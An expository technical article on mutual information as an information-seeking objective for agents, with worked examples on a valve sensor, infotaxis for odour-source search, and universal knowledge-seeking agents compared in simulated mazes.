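# Mutual information as an information-seeking objective for agents

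## What mutual information measures and how it can serve as a goal

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Claude Shannon introduced it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to work out how much of a message gets through a noisy channel, and Robert Fano later named it. Statisticians have since used it to choose between experiments, and neuroscientists have used it to measure how much a nerve cell's response reveals about a stimulus. It can also serve as the goal of an artificial agent.

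In this literature, an agent is any system that takes actions and receives observations in return, such as a robot or a program moving through a simulated maze. Most agents work towards a reward that somebody else has specified. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) calls this reward extrinsic, because an expert writes it for a particular task (the score in a video game, for example). An agent can instead pursue an intrinsic objective, which it computes from its own beliefs and observations. One possible objective is the mutual information between what the agent is about to observe and what it holds beliefs about. An agent that maximises this quantity acts to find things out. Designers who also care about a task can use a weighted sum of the two rewards.

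Seeking mutual information is more useful than seeking surprise, though surprise is a simpler goal, because many surprising observations are worthless. Dice rolls, for example, are highly unpredictable but reveal nothing about the weather. An agent that seeks unpredictable observations will keep rolling dice forever, while one that seeks mutual information with the weather will look out of the window.

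### Entropy, and how much of it is left

Write S for the thing the agent is uncertain about, and p(s) for the probability it gives to each possible value s. The entropy of S is

H(S) = Σ p(s) log(1/p(s)),

where the sum runs over all the values. Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, describes log(1/p(s)) as the surprise of finding that S has the value s: zero for a certainty, large for a long shot. Entropy is the average surprise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit; natural logarithms give nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If n values are equally likely the entropy is log n, so a string of 8 random binary digits, with its 256 equally likely values, has an entropy of 8 bits.

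Shannon derived the formula from three required properties. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely options, more options should mean more uncertainty. Breaking a choice into stages should not change the total uncertainty, provided each later stage is weighted by the probability of reaching it. For example, a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 must have the same entropy as a fair coin flip followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Only the formula above has all three properties, apart from the choice of unit. Shannon gave the proof little weight and thought the real justification for the definition lay in its implications.

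Suppose an agent has to track whether a valve is open or shut, and believes with probability 0.9 that it is open. The entropy of that belief is 0.9 × log(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log(1/0.1), or 0.47 bits. The agent can consult a sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether the valve is open or shut. How much information should the agent expect to gain from one reading?

Bayes' rule turns the agent's belief before the reading (the prior) into its belief afterwards (the posterior). The sensor reads "open" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability that the valve is open then rises to 0.81/0.82, about 0.988. It reads "shut" with probability 0.18. Half of those "shut" readings are wrong, so the probability that the valve is open falls to 0.5. The entropy of the posterior is 0.095 bits after "open" and 1 bit after "shut".

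Write O for the observation. The conditional entropy H(S|O) is the average of those two posterior entropies, with each reading weighted by its probability:

H(S|O) = 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bits.

Mutual information is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O) = 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21 bits.

On average, then, one look at the sensor removes a little under half of the agent's uncertainty about the valve.

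### Three ways to write the same number

The definition looks lopsided, as if S and O had different jobs. A few lines of algebra show that they don't. Let p(s,o) be the joint probability of a state and an observation. Summing p(s,o) over all observations gives p(s), so both entropies can be sums over pairs: H(S) is Σ p(s,o) log(1/p(s)), and H(S|O) is Σ p(s,o) log(1/p(s|o)). Subtract the second sum from the first and the logarithms combine:

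I(S;O) = Σ p(s,o) log [ p(s|o) / p(s) ].

Multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by p(o). Since p(s|o) × p(o) is just p(s,o), this gives

I(S;O) = Σ p(s,o) log [ p(s,o) / (p(s) p(o)) ],

in which S and O can change places without changing anything. Now divide the top and bottom by p(s) instead. The fraction becomes p(o|s)/p(o), and the same steps in reverse lead to

I(S;O) = H(O) − H(O|S).

This version is revealing for an agent because it separates out noise. H(O) is the unpredictability of the observation, and H(O|S) is the irreducible noise that would remain even if the agent knew S. Shannon described the difference as the amount received "less the part of this which is due to noise". For the valve, the readings split 0.82 to 0.18, so H(O) is 0.68 bits. Even if the agent knew the valve's position, it would still face a 10% chance of a wrong reading, so H(O|S) is 0.47 bits. This equals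 H(S) only because both happen to be 90/10 splits. The difference is again 0.21 bits.

Because mutual information is symmetric, it can also be computed as H(O) − H(O|S). *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021) points out that this form involves only entropies of the observation, so a program can score a possible measurement without refitting its model to each result it might produce.

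The remaining form compares beliefs directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution p from a distribution q is Σ p log(p/q). It measures how far p lies from q, although it isn't a true distance, because swapping p and q changes the answer. Go back to the sum with p(s|o)/p(s) in it, and add up over s separately for each observation. What comes out is

I(S;O) = Σ p(o) × KL( posterior after o ‖ prior ),

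with the sum now running over observations. Mutual information is therefore the average distance by which an observation moves the agent's belief. The "open" reading moves it by 0.096 bits and the "shut" reading by 0.74, and 0.82 × 0.096 + 0.18 × 0.74 is, once more, 0.21.

This form also shows that mutual information can't be negative. For any positive x, the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1. Setting x = q/p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is never above zero. The left side is minus the KL divergence, so a KL divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative either, and it is zero exactly when S and O are independent. Because mutual information also equals H(S) − H(S|O), an observation never increases uncertainty on average.

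The formulas also apply to continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums. Entropy can then be negative, but differences in entropy keep their meaning. Commenges shows that the entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant. The information gained is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the standard deviation shrinks, so halving the standard deviation gains one bit.

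### A good reading can leave the agent less certain

The words "on average" matter a great deal. Here are the two readings side by side, in bits:

| Sensor reads | Probability | Belief that the valve is open | Entropy afterwards | Fall in entropy | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| "shut" | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0.74 |
| Average | | | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

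The "shut" reading more than doubles the agent's uncertainty, from 0.47 bits to 1. This is appropriate, because the agent was fairly sure about the valve and has now met evidence to the contrary. But two ways of measuring the information from a single reading disagree even about which reading was more informative. By the fall in entropy, the unsurprising "open" reading brings positive information and the "shut" reading brings negative information. By the KL divergence, the "shut" reading brings more than seven times as much information as the "open" one. The two measures match only when averaged over the possible readings. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) accordingly treats mutual information as a property of the whole experiment, "not of one realized posterior".

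Commenges gives another example. A passenger knows that an engine catches fire on one flight in a thousand, that a plane with a burning engine crashes half the time, and that other planes don't crash. The entropy of whether this plane will crash is about 0.006 bits. (Commenges prints 0.0043, which is the figure in nats.) If the passenger looks out and sees flames, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. But looking out lowers the expected entropy to 0.001 bits, because flames are so rare.

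Even researchers who work with these quantities get this wrong. In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) describes replying on Twitter that information gain can never be negative, although a table in one of Gureckis's own papers had a negative entry. The confusion was partly about vocabulary, because information theorists tend to use "information gain" for the average and cognitive scientists for the result of a single observation. Two separate names are safer. Expected information gain is the average the agent computes before it acts, which is the mutual information, and realised information gain is what one observation did to the agent's belief.

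Gureckis adds a warning that matters more for agents. The guarantee holds for averages under the agent's own prior. If the prior is wrong, the average entropy reduction over what really happens can be negative, as Fred Callaway found in simulations that Gureckis describes. Suppose the agent meets a long series of valves and gives each a 0.9 chance of being open, when only half of them are. The two readings then come up equally often, so entropy falls by 0.37 bits half the time and rises by 0.53 bits the other half. The average is a rise of about 0.08 bits per valve, where the agent expected a fall of 0.21. The agent's beliefs still improve, because it started out overconfident, so grading it by the entropy it removed would penalize it for correcting a mistake. The average KL divergence, by contrast, is 0.42 bits, twice what the agent expected.

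KL divergence also has a drawback as a reward for each observation, because an agent can earn reward from a sequence that leaves its belief where it began. Suppose the sensor reads "shut" and then "open", and the agent's belief goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and back to 0.9. Measured by entropy, the agent loses 0.53 bits and then regains them, for a total of zero. Measured by KL divergence, it gains 0.74 bits from the first reading and 0.53 from the second, for a total of 1.27. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (2006), which deals with nerve cells, states that the KL measure is the only way of dividing mutual information among single outcomes that never gives a negative value, but that its values for successive observations don't add up to the value for the whole sequence.

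### From comparing experiments to choosing actions

In Shannon's theory, the receiver takes whatever signal arrives. The statistician D. V. Lindley (1956) made gaining information a goal in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. Lindley put a prior over an unknown parameter and compared experiments by how much information each would provide about it on average. He intended the method for research whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He also proved that any experiment is informative on average, as long as the probabilities of the data depend at all on the parameter.

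*Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with giving a decision-theoretic justification, in 1979, for measuring knowledge with logarithms. Lindley's own reasons had not come from decision theory. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents Bernardo's justification as a forecasting problem. The experimenter announces a probability for every possible value of the unknown, then scores the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Under this rule, an honest forecast has the best expected score. An honest forecaster expects to score −H(S) without the data and −H(S|O) with it, and the expected improvement is the mutual information. For the valve, the expected score rises from −0.47 to −0.26. An agent that maximises mutual information therefore acts like a forecaster who is scored by this rule and can choose what to observe before forecasting.

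Choosing what to look at brings in the action. Different actions a lead to different observations, so the agent has a separate quantity I(S;O|a) for each action open to it, and it takes the action with the largest. Statisticians call the action a "design" and the quantity "expected information gain"; *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses the same formula. In a small problem the calculation is easy to describe. For each action, the agent runs through the observations that might follow, works out the posterior each would produce, averages the posterior entropies and subtracts the result from its present entropy. If the act of looking leaves the valve alone, H(S) is the same for every action, and the agent might as well minimise the average posterior entropy. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* (2004) presents Lindley's proposal in much that way, with the negative entropy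 of the final posterior as the thing to maximise. (With two valve positions and two readings this is arithmetic; for realistic models it can be very hard.)

Now put a second instrument next to the sensor: a box that emits 8 random binary digits and has no connection with the valve.

| Action | H(O), unpredictability | H(O given S), noise | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the valve sensor | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
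| Read the random box | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An agent that maximised H(O) would read the box, because its entropy is much higher than the sensor's. An agent that maximises mutual information reads the sensor, because knowing the position of the valve would not make the box more predictable. All 8 bits of the box's entropy are noise, and the subtraction removes them. The KL form leads to the same choice, because the agent's belief about the valve stays at 0.9 whichever of the 256 strings appears.

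Shannon had made the same point about channels. If a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong, it transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the noise grows until the output has nothing to do with the input, half of the digits will still be correct by luck. Counting correct digits would then give a rate of 500 bits a second, but H(O) − H(O|S) gives zero, since the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin.

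Maximizing H(O) alone works when every available action has the same amount of noise. The second term is then constant, so the most unpredictable observation is also the most informative one. *Optimal experimental design* calls this strategy maximum entropy sampling. It goes wrong when some sources are noisier than others, which is usually the case for an agent that can roam freely.

An observation's expected information gain cannot exceed the agent's current uncertainty, so even a perfect sensor would give this agent only 0.47 bits. This limit usually falls as the agent learns. Suppose the agent can read the same sensor again, with a fresh and independent 10% chance of error. The expected gain from a second reading is just 0.03 bits if the first was "open", but 0.53 bits if it was "shut", which is more than the first reading's expected gain. The agent therefore has more to gain from checking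 again when the first reading is surprising. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains average 0.12 bits, which brings the expected total for both readings to 0.33 bits. Expected gains add up in this way, unlike realised KL divergences. Once the agent is certain about the valve, every action scores zero and the objective gives it no reason to choose one over another. At no stage does the objective favour the valve being open or shut.

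### What counts as an internal state

Everything so far has depended on S being the position of the valve. Descriptions of information-seeking agents often speak more loosely, of information shared between an agent's observations and its "internal states", and several different things go by that name. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, are unusually careful about this. They separate the real state of the environment, the agent's model of that state, the parameters of the model, and the agent's memory, and give each its own symbol. (Their S stands for sensor values, which play the part of O in the valve example.)

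If S is the variable that represents a hidden state of the world in the agent's model, an information-seeking agent tries to find out what is currently the case. If S is a parameter, it tries to find out how things work. An observation can be informative about one and tell the agent nothing about the other. Suppose an agent is certain that a valve is open, but doesn't know whether its sensor is the usual one, which is right 90% of the time, or a broken one that reads "open" and "shut" at random. It thinks both are equally likely. A reading then carries no information about the valve, but it carries 0.15 bits about the sensor. The agent will therefore keep taking readings if S is the sensor's reliability, but has no reason to take any if S is the state of the valve.

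A hypothesis about the environment is a complete account of how the world responds to actions. The distinction between a hypothesis and a parameter isn't sharp. In the model that Biehl and colleagues use, each full setting of the parameters defines an environment, so beliefs about parameters are also beliefs about which environment the agent is in. Their objective for a knowledge-seeking agent is the mutual information between future sensor values and those parameters, given a sequence of actions.

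*A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* allows the target to be even more abstract, such as the predictions someone will later want from the model. Being able to choose the target is useful because entropy doesn't depend on what a variable's values mean. Commenges illustrates the problem with two storm forecasts. One puts the wind at around 100 km/h, give or take 10. The other gives even odds of about 50 or about 200, give or take 3. The first forecast has higher entropy because its probability is less concentrated, but anyone deciding whether to evacuate would find the second far more uncertain. Commenges therefore changes the variable to whether the wind will exceed 150 km/h. For that variable, the second forecast has one bit of entropy and the first has almost none. An agent seeking information about the exact wind speed may well make different measurements from one seeking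 information about the threshold, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is right.

The agent's physical memory differs from the other things "internal state" could mean. Biehl and colleagues give their agents a "perfect memory" that stores every past sensor value and action. Suppose a designer took "internal state" to mean this memory and told the agent to maximise the mutual information between what it observes and what it stores. The agent then reads the random box and copies the 8 digits into memory, M. Before the reading, M's future contents are as uncertain as the digits, so H(M) is 8 bits. After the reading, no uncertainty about M remains. The mutual information is therefore 8 bits, the most that 8 digits could give, but the agent knows no more about the valve than before.

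The valve sensor would put only 0.68 bits into the same memory, so this agent prefers the box. In H(O) − H(O|M), the second term was meant to remove the noise, but it is zero because a perfect copy of the observation leaves no uncertainty about it. Only H(O) remains, so the objective again favours unpredictability, which also causes trouble for some idealised learners and for neural-network agents. Biehl and colleagues avoid this because their agents use the memory as evidence and measure the information gained about the parameters. Both designs can fairly be described as reducing the agent's uncertainty, but in Biehl and colleagues' design that uncertainty is about the world, while here it is about what the agent is about to write to memory.

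Empowerment is a different objective that also uses mutual information. It is the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its actions and its later observations. In a deterministic environment, it leads the agent to places from which it can reach the greatest number of different states. Empowerment rewards influence rather than learning, so an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works can still pursue it.

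## A searcher that follows information to find the source of a smell

A moth looking for a mate, or a robot looking for a gas leak, often has little information about where the source is. In still air, a searcher can move towards the stronger smell, much as bacteria swim up a gradient of food. This method fails in turbulent air, which breaks the odour into scattered patches, so a distant searcher smells nothing for a long time, catches one whiff, and then smells nothing again. Averaging over time would recover the gradient in principle, but the average concentration can fall exponentially with distance, so a distant searcher would have to wait a very long time for a usable average.

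Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman (2007), in *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients*, proposed that the searcher instead make whichever move it expects to teach it most about where the source is. Its objective at each step is the mutual information I(S;O), where the internal state S is the position of the source, a hidden state of the world, and O is what the searcher observes after its next move.

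### The belief map and the detection model

The searcher moves on a grid and keeps a belief map, which gives each cell a probability of containing the source. To update the map it needs a detection model: the average number of detections to expect at one place if the source is at another. Vergassola and colleagues derived theirs from a simple physical picture. The source emits particles at a rate R (each stands for a detectable patch of odour), turbulence scatters them, and they disappear after a limited lifetime. In three dimensions and without wind, a searcher of size a at distance d from the source detects them at an average rate of

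(aR/d) × e^(−d/λ),

where λ is roughly how far a particle travels in its lifetime. Wind adds a factor that makes detections likelier downwind of the source. The actual count is random. If the model predicts μ detections on average during one step, the probability of exactly k is μ^k e^(−μ)/k!, and the probability of silence is e^(−μ).

The searcher updates the map using Bayes' rule. After k detections, it multiplies each cell's probability by the chance of k detections if the source were in that cell, then rescales the map so that it sums to one. A whiff raises the probability of nearby cells, especially those upwind. Because a source close by would probably have produced a whiff, silence makes nearby cells less likely. The probability of any cell that the searcher has entered without finding the source drops to zero. The map then contains everything the searcher has learned about the source's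 location, so the searcher doesn't need to keep its history.

### Scoring a move

Write H for the entropy of the present map and p for the probability that the source is in the cell the searcher is thinking of entering. The expected change in entropy is

p × (−H) + (1 − p) × (ρ₀ΔH₀ + ρ₁ΔH₁ + ρ₂ΔH₂ + …),

where ρₖ is the probability of k detections in that cell and ΔHₖ is the change in entropy that would follow. The searcher works this out for each neighbouring cell and for standing still, then takes the option with the largest expected fall.

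The first term covers the chance that the source is in the next cell. It favours the likeliest cells, because finding the source would remove all the remaining uncertainty. The second term covers what the searcher would learn from detecting a smell, or not detecting one, if the source turned out not to be there. It favours cells where that result would best distinguish between the remaining candidate locations. The searcher therefore has some reason to approach the source even without a reward for arriving.

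(Vergassola and colleagues compute the ρₖ from a single average detection rate. The exact mutual information needs the probabilities themselves to be averaged over the map. The two nearly agree when detections are rare.)

A small example shows the two terms at work. Suppose the source is equally likely to be in any of four cells, two on the left and two on the right, so that H is 2 bits. The searcher can enter any cell in one move, and entering a cell reveals only whether the source is there. With probability 1/4 it finds the source and removes 2 bits. Otherwise three cells remain, with an entropy of 1.585 bits, and it has removed 0.415. The expected gain is

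1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits.

The searcher can instead use the move to take a reading that shows whether the source is in the left or right half. The reading can't find the source, so the first term is zero. But it always narrows the source's location from four cells to two, a gain of 1 bit. Infotaxis takes the reading first and gives up a one-in-four chance of immediate success.

### The original simulations, moths and robots

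Vergassola and colleagues simulated searches on a grid of 512 × 512 cells. The source emitted one particle per unit of time, and particles typically travelled about 50 cells. Without wind, the searcher spiralled outwards until its detections favoured one direction. With wind, it alternated between moving upwind and sweeping widely across the wind. For large starting distances, the average search time grew in proportion to the distance, whereas the time needed to average out the noise in the concentration grows exponentially with distance.

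The searcher was also tested on recordings of dye in a real turbulent jet, where it registered a detection only if the dye was about five times more concentrated than average. Patches of dye hold together, so one detection makes another likely, but the searcher's model treated detections as independent. It still reached the source, but took about twice as long as a search with independent detections.

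The crosswind sweeps closely resemble the flight of moths, though Vergassola and colleagues warned that similar paths needn't come from similar decisions. The resemblance is hard to test because, as *History dependence in insect flight decisions during odor tracking* explains, an insect's own movements determine what it smells. Nobody can therefore give a simulated searcher the same sequence of smells without pushing it off the path its algorithm would choose. *Development of automatic insect-tracking robot system for measuring local activity changes* takes a more indirect approach and calculates the entropy of a belief map from the moments when a silk moth's antenna responded to odour. This measures how much the moth could have learned from the smells, but doesn't show that the moth uses the information. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, think it implausible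 that animals run infotaxis as written, since it needs a perfect memory, a map and a detection model.

*A Novel Distributed Hybrid Cognitive Strategy for Odor Source Location* reports that Moraud and colleagues evaluated infotaxis under sparse conditions with both robot experiments and simulations, but most of the detailed evidence still comes from simulation.

### Why the most informative step may not shorten the search

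In the four-cell example, a searcher that takes the reading first reaches the source on its second or third move, or 2.5 moves on average. One that ignores the reading and visits the cells in turn reaches it on its first, second, third or fourth move, which also averages 2.5. Taking the reading makes the length of the search more predictable but doesn't shorten it on average.

If the reading is right 98% of the time, it is still worth 0.86 bits, so infotaxis still takes it first. But the average search now lasts 2.54 moves, and visiting the cells in turn is faster. Infotaxis would have an advantage if the task were only to know where the source is. With a perfect reading, infotaxis would always find this out in two moves, while visiting the cells in turn would take 2.25 on average, because the last cell needs no visit.

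Entropy also ignores distance. A searcher that knows exactly where the source is has zero entropy whether the source is one cell away or a hundred. Loisy and Eloy found that this really happens when a strong source gives itself away from afar: the infotactic searcher has nothing left to learn and gets "lost". (They note that the repair is easy: tell it to walk to the source once it knows the position.)

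Loisy and Eloy found searches faster than infotaxis by training neural networks to predict the remaining search time from the belief map. They enlarged the networks until the resulting searches stopped improving, which suggests the searches are close to optimal but doesn't prove it. With no wind, these searches were 20–50% shorter than infotaxis on a line and 5–15% shorter on a two-dimensional grid.

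Searches on a line show how infotaxis loses time. When no detections come, it walks to one end and then all the way back to the other. The near-optimal searcher goes back and forth around its starting point, a little further each time. This makes sense because a search begins with a whiff, so the source is probably near. Infotaxis doesn't turn back sooner because it looks only one step ahead. The first step back would take it into a cell it has already checked, where it would learn little, and it can't take into account the unchecked cells further on.

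Loisy and Eloy also tested a version that maximises the information gained over several steps. It cut the search time by 40% on the shortest line they tried but by only 7% on the longest, and in one two-dimensional case a five-step version did worse than the one-step original. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the searcher is still maximising information rather than minimising time.

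A better remedy is to put distance into the score. For a map with entropy H in bits and an average distance D to the source, Loisy and Eloy's "space-aware infotaxis" minimises the expected value of

log₂(D + 2^(H−1) − 1/2).

Here 2^H is the effective number of cells that could still contain the source, and checking them takes about half that many steps on average, so the bracket is a rough estimate of the time remaining. This rule looks only one step ahead and has no parameters to tune, yet it performed very close to the neural networks in every case Loisy and Eloy compared. However, it needs some detections, and with a very weak source the searcher can return to the middle of its spiral and stay trapped there.

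Infotaxis still does well, though not quite for the reason first given. Vergassola and colleagues argued that entropy sets a minimum on the expected search time, so an efficient searcher has to reduce it. Loisy and Eloy object that this minimum holds only if no further detections arrive. They prefer an older argument from robot navigation. A searcher that learns which of two situations it is in can always ignore the news and carry on as before, so the news can't lengthen the best possible search on average. Information is therefore never harmful to a searcher that plans well, but the argument doesn't show how much it helps, and one bit may save a hundred steps or none.

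The drawback of seeking information matters more when the source moves. In *Olfactory pursuit*, Carbone, Piro and colleagues (2026) had a searcher chase a target of equal speed across a grid 51 cells wide. Infotaxis was nearly optimal when the target changed direction often, but when the target kept going straight for long stretches, it did no better than a random walk that ignored smells. Carbone and colleagues then added a term for intercepting the target at its predicted position. For a target that held its course for 25 steps on average, the best mixture gave 90% of the weight to interception and improved the search time by about 70%. Keeping some weight on information still helped, because a searcher that only chases can follow false leads. *Switched Turn-based Adaptive Source Seeking Strategy* (2026) likewise reports that a mixture did better in simulation than either of its components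 alone.

### Exact information, inexact planning

Infotaxis can calculate its objective exactly because the list of possibilities is short and the detection model is known. One test case in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (Loisy and Heinonen, 2023) has a grid of 19 × 19 cells, four moves and four possible observations (finding the source, or zero, one or two detections). So the searcher only has to compute 16 possible next maps, each with at most 361 entries, and average their entropies.

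The shortest search is harder to compute because the value of each move depends on every later move and observation, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. Loisy and Eloy calculate that on a 10 × 10 grid, with four possible moves and three possible observations per step, 100 steps lead to more possible belief maps than atoms in the observable universe. Planners therefore approximate the shortest search. *Entropy Reduction Across Odor Fields* (Magalhães and Marques, 2025) reports that even the one-step calculation can be demanding for a small robot to run in real time.

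### When the detection model is wrong

A searcher that calculates information exactly can still fail if its model of the environment is wrong. In *Limits on the performance of Infotaxis under inaccurate modelling of the environment*, Duque Rodríguez, Gómez-Ullate and Mejía-Monasterio (2014) varied how strong the searcher assumed the source to be. Searches still worked when the assumed emission rate was between 0.5 and 2.5 times the true one. A searcher that assumed too weak a source took frequent whiffs as a sign that it was very close, and became certain of the wrong place. Its entropy fell almost to zero, so it had succeeded by its own objective without finding the source. A searcher that assumed too strong a source thought it was still far away, wandered towards the edges of the grid and never finished.

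Planners can suffer even more from a wrong model. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) compares a near-optimal planner with infotaxis in wind, starting from a point 49 steps from the source. The table gives the average number of steps beyond those 49:

| Rule | Model correct | Air more turbulent than assumed | Air less turbulent than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
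| Near-optimal planner | 39 | 349 | 91 |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 44 | 179 | 80 |
| Infotaxis | 76 | 175 | 120 |

With a correct model, the planner wastes about half as many steps as infotaxis. In air more turbulent than the model assumes, it wastes twice as many as infotaxis and fails to reach the source within 10,000 steps in 2.6% of searches, compared with 0.01% for infotaxis. The planner relies on details of the model that no longer match the environment. Infotaxis searches more cautiously, which slows it when the model is correct but makes it more reliable when the model is wrong.

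Ignoring correlations between detections is a subtler error, because the model can have the right probability of a whiff at every location and still be wrong about the sequence. In *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025) simulated the turbulence itself and tested searchers in it. The planner generally still outperformed the infotaxis family in a strong wind. Without wind, where correlations are strongest, the infotaxis family beat the planner at all five correlation settings drawn from the simulated flow, and plain infotaxis was the best of the family at three.

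Taking extra readings between moves made the search worse. The searcher counted several whiffs of one patch as separate pieces of evidence, so its map could peak sharply in the wrong place. Giving the planner a model of the correlation between successive readings typically shortened the wasted time by 5–15%, but the planner still did not match the infotaxis family in windless air.

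## An idealised agent that wants only to learn which world it is in

An infotaxis searcher treats its detection model as certain and is uncertain only about the position of the source, so a wrong model leads to false confidence about that position. A more ambitious design has the agent learn how its environment works. In the extreme case, the agent starts with every possible hypothesis about its environment and acts to find out which one is true.

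Orseau (2011) proposed an agent of this kind in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, and Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed one for environments that contain randomness. The internal state S is now the identity of the environment. Each value of S is a hypothesis, which gives the probability of every observation after any sequence of actions. The list of hypotheses can be countably infinite, and it may include every environment that a computer program could simulate. No machine could run the agent with such a list, but the design is meant to show what an information-seeker would do with unlimited computation.

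### AIXI without the rewards

Both designs are variations on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeker. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It gives every computable environment an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, works through every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward.

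Orseau criticised AIXI because it needs a "teacher" to supply rewards, so it isn't fully autonomous, and because it can settle into suboptimal behaviour. He kept AIXI's way of forming beliefs and planning, but replaced the reward with a measure of what the agent learns. Unlike a reward-seeker, the resulting knowledge-seeker doesn't have to decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows, because it only explores.

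Like AIXI, the knowledge-seeker plans far ahead, so unlike infotaxis, it will take actions that yield no information if they let it learn enough later. Because its only aim is to gain information, planning further ahead can only help.

### Actions are informative when hypotheses disagree

Write ν for a hypothesis, w(ν) for the agent's present belief in it, and ν(e) for the probability it gives to a percept e after some action. The agent's overall prediction is the average of its hypotheses, weighted by belief:

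ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

After the percept arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief w(ν|e) = w(ν) ν(e)/ξ(e). Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, follows Tor Lattimore in working out how much the agent should expect its uncertainty to fall. Start with the average fall in entropy over the percepts that might arrive:

Σₑ ξ(e) [ H(w) − H(w|e) ] = Σₑ ξ(e) Σ_ν [ w(ν|e) log w(ν|e) − w(ν) log w(ν) ].

By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) w(ν|e) is the same as w(ν) ν(e), which takes care of the first term. In the second term ξ(e) just sums to one, and so does ν(e), so one can take the place of the other. The two logarithms then combine:

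Σ_ν w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log [ w(ν|e) / w(ν) ].

By Bayes' rule again, the fraction inside the logarithm equals ν(e)/ξ(e). The inner sum is therefore a KL divergence, and

expected information gain = Σ_ν w(ν) × KL( ν ‖ ξ ).

This is the mutual information between the identity of the environment and the next percept. The formula compares each hypothesis's prediction with the overall prediction and weights the difference by the agent's belief in that hypothesis. An action has value if plausible hypotheses assign different probabilities to its outcomes. If they all assign the same probabilities, every ν equals ξ and the action has no value, however random its outcome.

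Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds, which it thinks equally likely. Pulling a lever lights a lamp 90% of the time in one world and 10% of the time in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, the predicted chance of the lamp lighting is 50%. Each world's own prediction diverges from this average by 0.53 bits, so pulling the lever is worth 0.53 bits. The agent can also watch a badly tuned television that shows one of 256 patterns at random. The patterns have the same probabilities in both worlds, so watching it is worth zero bits.

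The agent that maximises this quantity is called KL-KSA, short for Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau's 2011 designs were simpler and rewarded the agent for improbable percepts. Shannon-KSA receives −log ξ(e), which averages out to the entropy of the overall prediction, while Square-KSA receives −ξ(e), which averages out to −Σ ξ(e)². Here is what each agent expects from the two actions:

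| Action | KL-KSA | Shannon-KSA | Square-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 0.53 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Watch the television | 0 | 8 | −0.004 |

KL-KSA pulls the lever and the other two watch television. They are "entropy-seeking" agents: they maximise unpredictability without subtracting the noise.

The simpler designs work if nothing in the world is random. If every hypothesis predicts each percept with certainty, the agent can be surprised only because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. A lever that always lit the lamp in one world and never in the other would be worth exactly 1 bit to both KL-KSA and Shannon-KSA. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that the two objectives coincide for deterministic environments, except when some programs stop producing output. This leaves part of the probability unassigned, and an entropy-seeker can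 then fail to seek knowledge even without noise.

### Three agents in a maze

Aslanides put all three agents into mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, using software that runs in a web browser. Each agent could move in four directions or stand still, and could see only which neighbouring tiles were walls. Its score was the percentage of reachable tiles it visited.

For the noise test, Aslanides placed a tile next to the starting position that emitted random percepts. These came from an alphabet so large that each percept was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stopped exploring and stayed to watch the tile. KL-KSA explored normally, since nothing the tile emitted could change the entropy of its beliefs. Aslanides built the tile to trap the entropy-seekers, so the result illustrates the formulas but doesn't show how often such traps would occur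 by chance.

The comparison is fairer in a maze without the noise tile, for which Aslanides gives exact scores. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 at each step. The agents did not seek the reward, but they could learn from whether it appeared. Each agent planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs of 200 steps each.

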